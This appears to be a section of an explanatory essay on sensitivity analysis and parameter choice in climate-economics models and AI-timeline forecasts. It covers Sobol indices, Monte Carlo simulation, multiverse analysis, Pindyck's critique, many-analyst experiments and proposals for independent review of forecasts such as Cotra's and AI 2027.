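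| Input | Values tried | Waits in years | Length of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1.5 and 0.375 | 8 and 32 | 24 |
| Gap | 8 and 18 | 11 and 24 | 13 |

Growth has the longer bar, but the chart doesn't show what happens if both guesses are wrong. A gap of 8 with growth of 1.5 gives 5 years, and a gap of 18 with growth of 0.375 gives 48. The order of the bars also depends on the range assumed for each guess. If the gap could be wrong by a factor of three, its bar would stretch from 5 to 48 years and move to the top.

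More inputs make the problem worse. Saltelli and colleagues picture all the possible combinations of inputs as a cube, with the best guesses at its centre. Changing one input at a time tests only combinations inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25% with ten.

Even the starting point can change which input appears to matter most. Quiggin (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis*, argued that varying the Stern Review's inputs quickly shows that pure time preference is crucial. The table below shows a test of this on the discount rate alone, switching each term of the Ramsey rule from one economist's value to the other's.

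| Term switched | Change from Stern's 1.4% | Change from Nordhaus's 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Time preference (0.1% or 1.5%) | +1.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Curvature (1 or 2) | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Growth (1.3% or 2%) | +0.7 | −1.4 |
| Sum of the three changes | +3.4 | −4.8 |
| All three switched together | +4.1 | −4.1 |

Changing time preference has the largest effect when one starts from Stern's values, but changing curvature does when one starts from Nordhaus's. The separate effects don't add up to the full difference between the two in either case, because the rule multiplies curvature by growth, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

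Tol and Yohe (2009), in *The stern review*, found that Stern's results were sensitive to the time horizon and to how much people dislike risk and inequality, as well as to time preference. According to Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, Saltelli and d'Hombres (2010) examined the whole dispute and concluded that sensitivity analysis had not helped the participants support their conclusions, because the participants had changed only one factor at a time.

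### Break-even values

Break-even analysis starts from a decision and finds the value of an input that would reverse it. Suppose a government will prepare for AI now only if the wait is ten years or less. If the gap is 12 orders of magnitude, growth must be at least 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. If growth is 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, the gap must be 7.5 or less. Officials then only have to judge whether those values are believable, which is easier than agreeing on a best guess.

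Break-even values are among the most useful results of cost-benefit models. In Jones's model, for example, spending nothing is optimal if the risk of extinction is below 0.24%. But a break-even value for one input is correct only if all the other inputs are right. Together, a gap of 10 and growth of 1.0 also give a wait of ten years, although neither reaches its break-even value.

### Monte Carlo simulation

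A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs together. Suppose the factors of 1.5 and 2 are each one standard deviation of a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the gap is between 8 and 18. The median wait is still 16 years. There is an 80% chance that the wait is between 6 and 45 years, and a 28% chance that it is under 10.

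The range can become very wide in models with many inputs. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Models Are Wrong* warns that many small uncertainties multiply into huge ones. If ten independent inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, their product is uncertain by a factor of 3.6.

The simulation doesn't directly show which input is responsible for the spread, although plotting the results against each input gives a rough idea.

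### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based analysis divides the spread of the results among the inputs. The variance of a result, Y, is its average squared distance from its mean. The mathematician Ilya Sobol defined two indices for each input Xᵢ:

first-order index = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody learned the true value of Xᵢ. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if they learned everything except Xᵢ. The total index is larger than the first-order index if Xᵢ matters partly in combination with other inputs.

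The earlier example, with a gap of 9 or 15 and growth of 0.5 or 1.0, is small enough to work out by hand. Its four equally likely waits (18, 9, 30 and 15 years) have a variance of 58.5. Learning the growth rate changes the expected wait to 24 or 12 years. Those two averages have a variance of 36, so growth has a first-order index of 36/58.5, or 62%. The same calculation gives 35% for the gap. The other 4% (the figures are rounded) comes from the interaction between growth and the gap, since slow growth adds 9 years to the wait if the gap is 9 but 15 years if it is 15. The total indices, which include this interaction, are therefore 65% for growth and 38% for the gap.

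For the lognormal version, taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln(wait) = ln(gap) − ln(growth)

The variances of independent terms add, even when one term is subtracted from the other. The gap contributes (ln 1.5)² = 0.164 and growth contributes (ln 2)² = 0.480. Growth therefore accounts for about 75% of the variance in the logarithm of the wait and the gap for about 25%, with no combined effect. For the wait in years, growth alone accounts for 68% of the variance, the gap alone for 20% and their combination for 12%.

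A forecaster who fixes growth at 0.75 and varies only the gap leaves out three quarters of the variance in the logarithm of the wait. The 80% range for the wait narrows from 6–45 years to about 10–27, and the chance of a wait under ten years falls from 28% to 12%. Hobbhahn criticised Cotra's model for this kind of omission.

Most models are too complicated for such shortcuts, so analysts estimate the indices by simulation. *Modeling Microglia Activation and Inflammation-Based Neuroprotectant Strategies During Ischemic Stroke* (2020) applies the method to a medical model with 17 parameters, using 50,000 random samples. A common version has these steps:

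1. Draw two separate tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows and one column per input.
2. For each input i, make a table Cᵢ by copying A and replacing column i with the same column from B.
3. Run the model on every row of every table.
4. For the first-order index, multiply each result from B by the matching result from Cᵢ minus the one from A. Average these products and divide by the variance of Y.
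5. For the total index, square the difference between each result from A and the matching one from Cᵢ. Average the squares and divide by twice the variance.

The fourth step works because B and Cᵢ share only input i, so any correlation between their results must come from that input. The fifth works because A and Cᵢ differ only in input i.

With k inputs, this takes N × (k + 2) runs. If N is 10,000, the timeline formula needs 40,000 runs and a model with 33 parameters, like the AI Futures Model, needs 350,000. An analyst can estimate first-order indices with less computation by taking the runs from an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, sorting them by one input, cutting them into groups and calculating the average result in each group. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance, is approximately the first-order index. Anderson and colleagues use a refined version of this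 method.

### When inputs are linked

*Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) notes that Sobol worked out how to divide the variance of a model's output among independent inputs. In AI forecasts, the inputs are often linked. For example, someone who is optimistic about algorithms may choose both a small gap and fast growth, which makes gap size and growth rate negatively correlated.

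The growth rate and the remaining gap can be positively correlated because of how a modeller estimates the gap. The AI Futures Model converts past growth in the time horizon into effective compute. If effective compute has grown faster than the modellers think, each doubling of the horizon took more of it, so they underestimate both the growth rate and the remaining gap. The two errors then partly cancel. The table shows how such correlations affect the timeline formula.

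| Correlation between ln(gap) and ln(growth) | 80% range for the wait | Variance of ln(wait) removed by learning growth | Removed by learning the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5 to 55 years | 87% | 61% |
| 0 | 6 to 45 years | 75% | 25% |
| +0.5 | 7 to 35 years | 66% | 1% |

With a negative correlation, the two shares add up to more than 100%, because learning one input also provides information about the other. With a positive correlation of 0.5, learning the size of the gap barely helps predict the wait, because a larger gap lengthens the wait but also tends to come with faster growth, which shortens it by nearly as much. An analyst who assumes the inputs are independent could therefore spend years measuring the wrong one.

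### A climate model with 51 inputs

Anderson and colleagues applied these methods to DICE, Nordhaus's climate model. Nordhaus had varied the eight inputs he considered most important, each by up to six standard deviations from its mean. Raising productivity growth by four standard deviations increased emissions in 2105 from 19 billion to 104 billion tons of carbon a year, but raising it by six increased them only to 25 billion. Testing only the extreme value would have missed most of the effect.

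Nordhaus's test also showed that the price of a technology that could replace all fossil fuels had almost no effect on the social cost of carbon, which is the cost of the damage from one more ton of emissions. But when Anderson and colleagues varied the eight inputs together, productivity growth and that price had the strongest combined effect on the social cost of carbon. Combinations of two inputs accounted for 42% of its variance and 61% of the variance in emissions.

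They then ran the model 10,000 times, varying all 51 inputs by up to 10% in either direction. They ranked the inputs by how much fixing each one changed the whole distribution of results, rather than only its variance, which can mislead when results are skewed or inputs are linked.

| Result | Most influential input | Second | Rank of time preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost of carbon, 2005 | Capital's role in production | How steeply damage rises with temperature | 9 |
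| Emissions, 2105 | How steeply damage rises with temperature | Emissions per dollar of output | 15 |
| Temperature, 2105 | Initial productivity | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | 29 |
| Best carbon tax, 2015 | How steeply damage rises with temperature | Capital's role in production | 10 |
| Total utility over time | Curvature of utility | A coefficient of the carbon cycle | 6 |

None of Nordhaus's eight inputs ranked first for any of these results, and one of them, the limit on fossil fuels, never ranked above 13th. Anderson and colleagues conclude that analysts should vary every input before deciding which to study further.

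The low ranks for time preference don't mean that Stern and Nordhaus were arguing about something trivial, because a 10% change takes Nordhaus's 1.5% only to 1.35% or 1.65%, far from Stern's 0.1%. Anderson and colleagues assumed no prior knowledge, so they gave every input the same proportional range. They got consistent results with ranges of 5% and 20%, but those tests can't show what happens when people disagree much more about one input than another. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) addresses this by repeating a sensitivity analysis of DICE with different input distributions, since analysts often can't agree on one.

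### Testing the equations

Sobol indices measure a parameter's influence in an equation. If the equation is wrong, the parameter's influence in the world may be very different. One check is to fit different equations to the same data, as titotal did with METR's time horizons, and see whether their forecasts agree.

A *multiverse analysis* extends this to every reasonable combination of choices. The table below shows one for the time-horizon forecast that starts from Claude Opus 4.5. It combines METR's three doubling times with two thresholds for full coding automation and two curves, one of which is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

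| Years from late 2025 | 250 hours, exponential | 250 hours, superexponential | 20,000 hours, exponential | 20,000 hours, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Trend since 2023 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Trend since 2024 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

A *specification curve* sorts the same results and marks the choices behind each one. Here the results range from 1.1 to 6.4 years, with a median of 2.5, and five of the six longest waits occur with the 20,000-hour threshold.

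A variance-based analysis can also include choices like these by having the computer pick an equation at random in each run. If all 12 combinations count equally, the choice of trend accounts for 44% of the variance in the logarithm of the wait, the threshold for 40% and the curve for 14%.

The economist Edward Leamer proposed a stricter test in the 1980s for statistical models whose results depend on which variables the analyst includes. In *extreme bounds analysis*, the analyst reports the lowest and highest results from all the specifications and treats a conclusion as fragile if it doesn't hold at both ends. By this standard, the table's conclusion that arrival comes before 2033 is robust, but arrival before 2030 is fragile because it fails in two of the 12 cases. A single far-fetched specification can make almost any conclusion look fragile. If the analyst counts cases instead, adding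 several versions of a favourite assumption can shift the median, so the share of specifications that support a conclusion is not its probability.

*Backcasting* tests a model against the past, as titotal did by running the AI 2027 model backwards. An analyst can also start a model from an earlier date, using only the data available then, and compare its forecast with what happened. A good match is weaker evidence than a bad one, because past data can't test a process that has barely begun, such as AI taking over AI research.

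### Who chose the inputs?

*Sensitivity auditing* examines the people and decisions behind a model as well as its numbers. An auditor asks who chose the inputs, what they left out, and whether anyone made the uncertainty look larger or smaller to get a desired result. Saltelli and colleagues observe that regulated companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty to discourage regulation, while regulators tend to understate it. In AI forecasting, an auditor might notice that Epoch AI polled its own staff for the slowdown factor in the Direct Approach, or that Growiec and Prettner did not count longer lives among the benefits of AI.

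Even highly cited papers often do sensitivity analysis badly. Saltelli and colleagues took the 20 most cited articles on models and sensitivity analysis from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 fields, then discarded those with no relevant analysis, which left 280. By their count, 42% failed to explore the range of inputs properly. The figure could be as low as about 20% or as high as 65%, depending on how one treats papers that don't make clear whether their model is linear. Linearity matters because changing one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, but at least 61% of the papers used nonlinear ones.

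The results of an earlier survey of environmental and energy journals look even worse. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modelling*, found 1,190 articles with "sensitivity" in the title, abstract or keywords, but only 53 of them used systematic methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the articles used the word in another sense, such as the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide.

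One reason for the poor record may be that modellers are tempted to narrow their inputs, since an honest analysis may produce a range too wide to be useful to whoever commissioned it. Leamer suggested this explanation, and Saltelli and colleagues repeat it. PLOS's *whether environmental modellers are wrong* objects to such accusations and points out that modellers may instead lack computing power, time or statistical expertise.

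Neither survey covered AI forecasting. In that field, the AI Futures Model's builders call their own sensitivity analysis basic. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of AI companies test influential models, publish transparent sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes.

### Checking an AI forecast

Saltelli (2016) lists six steps for a sensitivity analysis that varies all inputs together, two of which involve other people in choosing the inputs and their distributions. The following version adapts them to an AI forecast and adds checks on the equations:

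1. Choose one result to test, such as the chance of full coding automation before 2030. The inputs that matter most for this may differ from those that matter most for the median date.
2. List every input and equation, who chose it and on what evidence. Note what the model leaves out.
3. Ask someone who disagrees with the forecast to give their own range for each input.
4. Find the break-even value of each input, and see whether it falls within either person's range.
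5. Draw all the inputs at random from each person's ranges, linking those that belong together, and run the model several thousand times.
6. Sort the runs by each input in turn and estimate its share of the variance.
7. Replace the most doubtful equation with a rival that fits the data about as well, and run the model again.
8. Start the model two or three years in the past and compare its forecast with what happened.

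The first four steps need only a calculator if the model is as simple as the timeline formula. Those steps alone often show whether two forecasters disagree about an input that could change the decision.

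## Can an analyst reach any conclusion by choosing the parameters?

The economist Robert Pindyck has accused climate economists of using models that can produce almost any answer the modeller wants, and critics make the same complaint about AI forecasts. The complaint applies least to arrival dates, because measurements now rule out many that a forecaster could have defended in 2020. Measurements rule out few estimates of catastrophe risk and hardly any value judgements.

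### Pindyck's charge

Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, examined models such as Nordhaus's DICE, which economists use to estimate the social cost of carbon. Nordhaus arrived at $11 a ton in one study, while Stern's recommendations implied more than $200. Pindyck attributed most of the gap to the discount rate, and economists can make reasonable arguments for a high or a low rate. Someone who already wants strict climate policy can choose a low rate, and the model then gives that opinion a "veneer of scientific legitimacy".

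Modellers can also choose the equations. Nordhaus assumed that economic damage depends on the square of the rise in temperature, and Pindyck objected that neither theory nor data favours the square over the cube. If, in a simplified version, both formulas give a 3% loss of GDP at 3°C of warming, then at 6°C the squared formula gives 11% and the cubed one 20%. The choice between them is a guess, because no modern economy has been through 6°C of warming.

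An analyst who uses Monte Carlo simulation still has this freedom, because they choose the distributions. Pindyck tried three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and got very different estimates of how much people should pay to avoid it. Sobol indices have the same problem, because they can only divide up the uncertainty that the analyst put into the model.

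Modellers can skew a result without being dishonest. They usually see the result while they are still choosing inputs, and they may stop adjusting once it looks reasonable. Few reviewers would object to a 20% change in an input that nobody has measured, but if ten such inputs are multiplied together, raising each by 20% makes the result about six times as large.

Two US agencies also valued a ton of carbon dioxide differently in 2008, according to Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*. The road-safety agency used $7, the midpoint between zero and $14, and five months later raised this to $33, the average of all 125 published estimates in a survey. The Environmental Protection Agency used $40 and $68, which came from the same survey, but it included only estimates since 1995 and separated them by discount rate.

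### The case for explicit models

Metcalf and Stock defended the models in the same journal symposium as Pindyck. They wanted agencies to keep sharing one public procedure, as agencies had done since 2010. Under it, officials ran three models on five economic scenarios, using discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 3% still nearly quadrupled the social cost of carbon for emissions in 2020, but individual agencies no longer chose their own rates.

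Metcalf and Stock also pointed out that refusing to give a number has consequences. In 2008 a US appeals court rejected fuel-economy rules, partly because the road-safety agency had called climate damage too uncertain to value and had therefore counted it as zero. Pindyck never argued for zero, although Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* says that opponents of climate policy misread his criticism. A government would make the same mistake with AI if it ignored every forecast because the parameters are uncertain, since it would in effect be planning for slow progress and low risk.

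Pindyck proposed asking experts how likely a few catastrophic outcomes are and putting their answers into a very simple model. In his example, there is a 20% chance that GDP falls by 10% in 50 years, a 10% chance of a 30% fall, and a 5% chance of a 50% fall. The average loss is 7.5% of GDP. But a dollar in 50 years is worth 50 cents today at Stern's discount rate and 7 cents at Nordhaus's, so the value of preventing the loss still varies sevenfold. Pindyck accepted that the rate would matter and suggested trying several.

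Metcalf and Stock replied that a panel of experts who couldn't use the existing models would be neither transparent nor safe from political pressure. That reply doesn't fully apply to Pindyck's 2015 paper, in which he lets experts draw on any model they like. He objects to using large, opaque models as if they could forecast. Metcalf and Stock concede that disputes over the discount rate reflect different philosophies and are unlikely to end soon. They are more optimistic about estimates of climate damage, because researchers are collecting better data on how weather affects crops, health and work.

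### How much room does a forecaster have?

With the two-parameter timeline formula, we can measure how far this freedom can move the arrival date. Cotra's anchors had median requirements from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, 5 to 18 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 could have defended any of these requirements, along with any growth rate from Cotra's 0.4 orders of magnitude a year to the 1.03 that Epoch AI later estimated.

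| What the forecaster has to accept | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ranges above | 2025 | 2065 |
| Growth of 1.03 orders of magnitude a year | 2025 | 2037 |
| The same growth, and no transformative AI by the end of 2026 | 2027 | 2037 |

In 2020 the forecaster could have picked almost any date in a 40-year range. Evidence since then, mostly about growth, has narrowed the range to about ten years. The absence of transformative AI so far rules out only the lowest compute requirements, and no measurement yet rules out the highest.

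A forecaster can regain much of the lost freedom to choose a conclusion by changing the model's structure. For example, if growth slowed to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year from now on, perhaps because money or chips ran short, the latest date would move from 2037 to about 2056. Past measurements can't rule out such a slowdown.

### Did the intuition come first?

Kokotajlo has recalled changing the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, Kokotajlo might as well admit that he started with an intuition and then looked for parameters to match it. Kokotajlo answered that he thought the reverse had happened, because playing with the model had changed his intuition. He granted that people often fit models to their intuitions, and he was happy for intuition to play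 a central part, since he uses models to state his intuitions clearly, refine them and sometimes change them.

The critic is right that Cotra's equations don't favour 2030 over 2050. Kokotajlo had earlier praised the model for being able to represent so many views. For example, someone who thinks a shortage of training data will hold AI back can enter a much higher compute requirement. Because the model can represent every view, it isn't evidence for any of them, but it is useful for showing which inputs people disagree about.

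But Kokotajlo may not have started from the date, because a person can have a firm intuition about how much compute AI needs without knowing what date it implies. The change he needed was also too large to go unnoticed. With Cotra's other inputs, a median of 2030 implied a typical compute requirement well below even that of her short-horizon anchor, which gave critics much more to dispute than the date alone would have.

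A forecast can also turn out right for the wrong reasons. The two-parameter formula gives 2032 with Cotra's original requirement and the faster growth that Epoch AI later estimated. Kokotajlo got a similar date by lowering the requirement. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, the date alone won't show which change was correct.

Eli Lifland faced a similar challenge in the discussion of titotal's critique of *AI 2027*. A commenter suspected that the technical details were free parameters that the modellers had tuned to support their intuitions. In that case, the forecast would show what some well-informed people believed, which is useful but much weaker evidence than a simple extrapolation of a measured trend. Lifland mostly agreed. He said he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and he accepted that so many free parameters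 were a reason to distrust the forecast.

He also said that the modelling had changed his mind. His expected date had moved earlier and then a little later, while Kokotajlo's had moved later, to 2028, largely because of the model. Another participant suggested using the model to check that the modellers' worldview didn't contradict existing trends. The commenter doubted this was much of a test, since someone with enough free parameters can find a trend to fit nearly any view.

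People are poor judges of why they believe things, so how the modellers responded to unwelcome results is better evidence of whether they tuned their parameters than what they remember. When corrections to the AI 2027 model delayed Lifland's median date by 27 months, he reported the change instead of adjusting other inputs to restore the old date. The agreement between Kokotajlo's three methods in August 2026 is less reassuring, because the forecast could be sound or he could have unconsciously chosen parameters that made the methods agree.

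### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

Honest analysts can get very different results from the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked each team to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the researchers, 83% had taught data analysis, and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method. The teams' results ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones.

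Breznau and colleagues recorded each team's decisions, expecting them to explain most of the differences in results, but the decisions explained very little. According to an earlier abstract of the study, more than 90% of the variance was unexplained, and expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted the results.

Other experiments have found a similar spread. When 29 analysts tested whether football referees were biased against darker-skinned players, each used a different statistical model, and their results ranged from modestly negative to strongly positive. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one dataset, and no two teams prepared the data in the same way.

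The immigration experiment probably overstates how much analysts disagree about a single question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, noted that the data contained several measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy, from pensions to housing. Teams that chose different measures were testing different hypotheses. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers start with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Other critics observed that the estimated effects were consistently small even when they differed in statistical significance. The organisers agreed in *Reply to Mathur et al* that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes.

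Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, report that the link between the teams' ideology and their results was no longer statistically significant after they corrected a coding error in an earlier analysis of the experiment. That analysis, by Borjas and Breznau (2026) in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the views on immigration policy that 158 of the researchers had stated before seeing the data. A working-paper version, which covers 1,253 statistical models, reports that teams who favoured immigration found more positive effects and teams who opposed it found more negative ones. The coding error had in effect excluded 80 results from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis of ideological bias.

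A wide spread of AI forecasts isn't by itself a sign of bias, because competent people can diverge without meaning to. The experiments are a weaker guide to how large the spread should be, because the survey teams chose a method and then let the data determine the answer, whereas AI forecasters often choose the most important numbers themselves. Forecasters also tend to have published a date already, which gives them something to defend.

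Running Cotra's model with different people's inputs is a rough version of such an experiment. The median was about 2050 with Cotra's inputs, 2041 with Shah's, 2030 with Kokotajlo's and 2090 with those of the tournament's superforecasters. The 60-year spread is alarming, but readers can trace it to particular inputs, whereas Breznau and colleagues mostly couldn't trace the spread in their own study to particular choices.

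### What limits the freedom

Several checks can stop a modeller from choosing inputs to get a desired result, but they work much better for dates than for risks or values.

| Constraint | Arrival dates | Risk of catastrophe | Value judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to past data | Strong for growth rates, weak for the shape of future growth | Very weak, with no past cases | Shows what people choose, which may not be what they ought to choose |
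| Predictions that fall due soon | Strong | Tests only the early steps | None |
| Published code | Exposes errors | Adds little when the model is a short multiplication | Exposes hidden assumptions |
| Inputs from people without a stake | Helpful if they know the field | Shows how widely people disagree | Shows how widely people share a value |
| Outside review | Strong | Can find missing routes and inconsistent answers | Can test whether the modeller applies a value consistently |

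Past data can rule out a curve that fits badly, but often more than one curve fits well, as titotal showed with two equally good fits to METR's data. Short-term predictions are harder to get right by tuning the parameters, because the modeller has to commit before seeing the result. The AI Futures Model did badly on such a test in 2026, when AI appeared to speed up research more than the model had predicted, and its builders changed their forecasts.

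Sarma and colleagues warn that a good short-term record doesn't guarantee good long-term forecasts. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips, then became a target that companies planned around. Similarly, a forecast of rapid AI progress can attract investment that helps make it come true.

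Near-term predictions are less useful for checking forecasts of catastrophe. They can test whether AI is becoming more capable, or whether developers can detect a model that deceives them, but the last steps of Carlsmith's chain leave no chance to compare the forecast with the result and try again. This is why the 2030 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's study were expected to bring the two groups only slightly closer together.

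Published code helped to expose errors in both fields. Auspurg and Brüderl found errors after reproducing the original numbers, and titotal exposed a problem by trying to run the AI 2027 model backwards, which the model's builders traced to a bug. Publishing code helps less when a model is too complicated for most readers to follow. Pindyck's example is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s forecast that the world would soon run short of natural resources. He argues that people trusted it partly because it came from a computer, although its main assumptions ignored how rising prices lead people to use less and find substitutes. Outsiders are more likely to notice such an omission in an eight-parameter model like Kwa's than in one with 33 parameters.

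People without a stake in the answer can still be wrong. The tournament's superforecasters had no reason to favour 2090, yet some of their inputs proved wrong within a year. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Professional superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and still underestimated it in the second year, although machine-learning researchers had improved by then. It might be better to ask people who know the field for their inputs before showing them the resulting date. Lifland did something like this when he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings of task length without checking what his estimates implied.

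Value judgements can be tested by applying them to other cases. No experiment can show that the right rate of pure time preference is 0.1%, but a modeller who uses that rate for AI should be willing to use it for climate change and pensions too. Nordhaus tested Stern's values with a thought experiment about a "wrinkle" in the climate, and Bostrom tested his own by asking who would accept a coin flip between death and a doubled lifespan. Such tests make it harder to choose a value only for the conclusion it gives in one model, though they don't force anyone to change their values.

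### Outside review

Sarma and colleagues want institutions to examine influential AI forecasts the way intelligence agencies challenge their own assessments. They propose that independent teams replicate Cotra's model and similar ones, and that other researchers build competing models with different structures. Red teams would look for circumstances in which a forecast fails. They also suggest a shared record of each major model's assumptions, so readers can see which assumptions lead to different predictions.

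The record would also show when models agree because one borrowed an assumption from another. Davidson followed Cotra in assuming slow progress in algorithms, so treating their forecasts as independent would have counted the same mistake twice.

Sarma and colleagues write that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the main models or find coding errors in them. That is a little harsh, given the checks by titotal, Hadshar, Crox and Kwa. But they chose what to check, and nobody was responsible for checking the rest.

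Reviewers would need to be independent of AI companies and open about who pays them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. OpenAI funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

Speed may be the hardest requirement to meet. Metcalf and Stock endorsed a proposal to revise the social cost of carbon about every five years, with regular reviews by the National Research Council, but the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts three times in 2026. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest timelines, most of the institutions they propose would arrive too late to matter. The shared record of assumptions is the exception, because a few people could compile a first version from published models in weeks.
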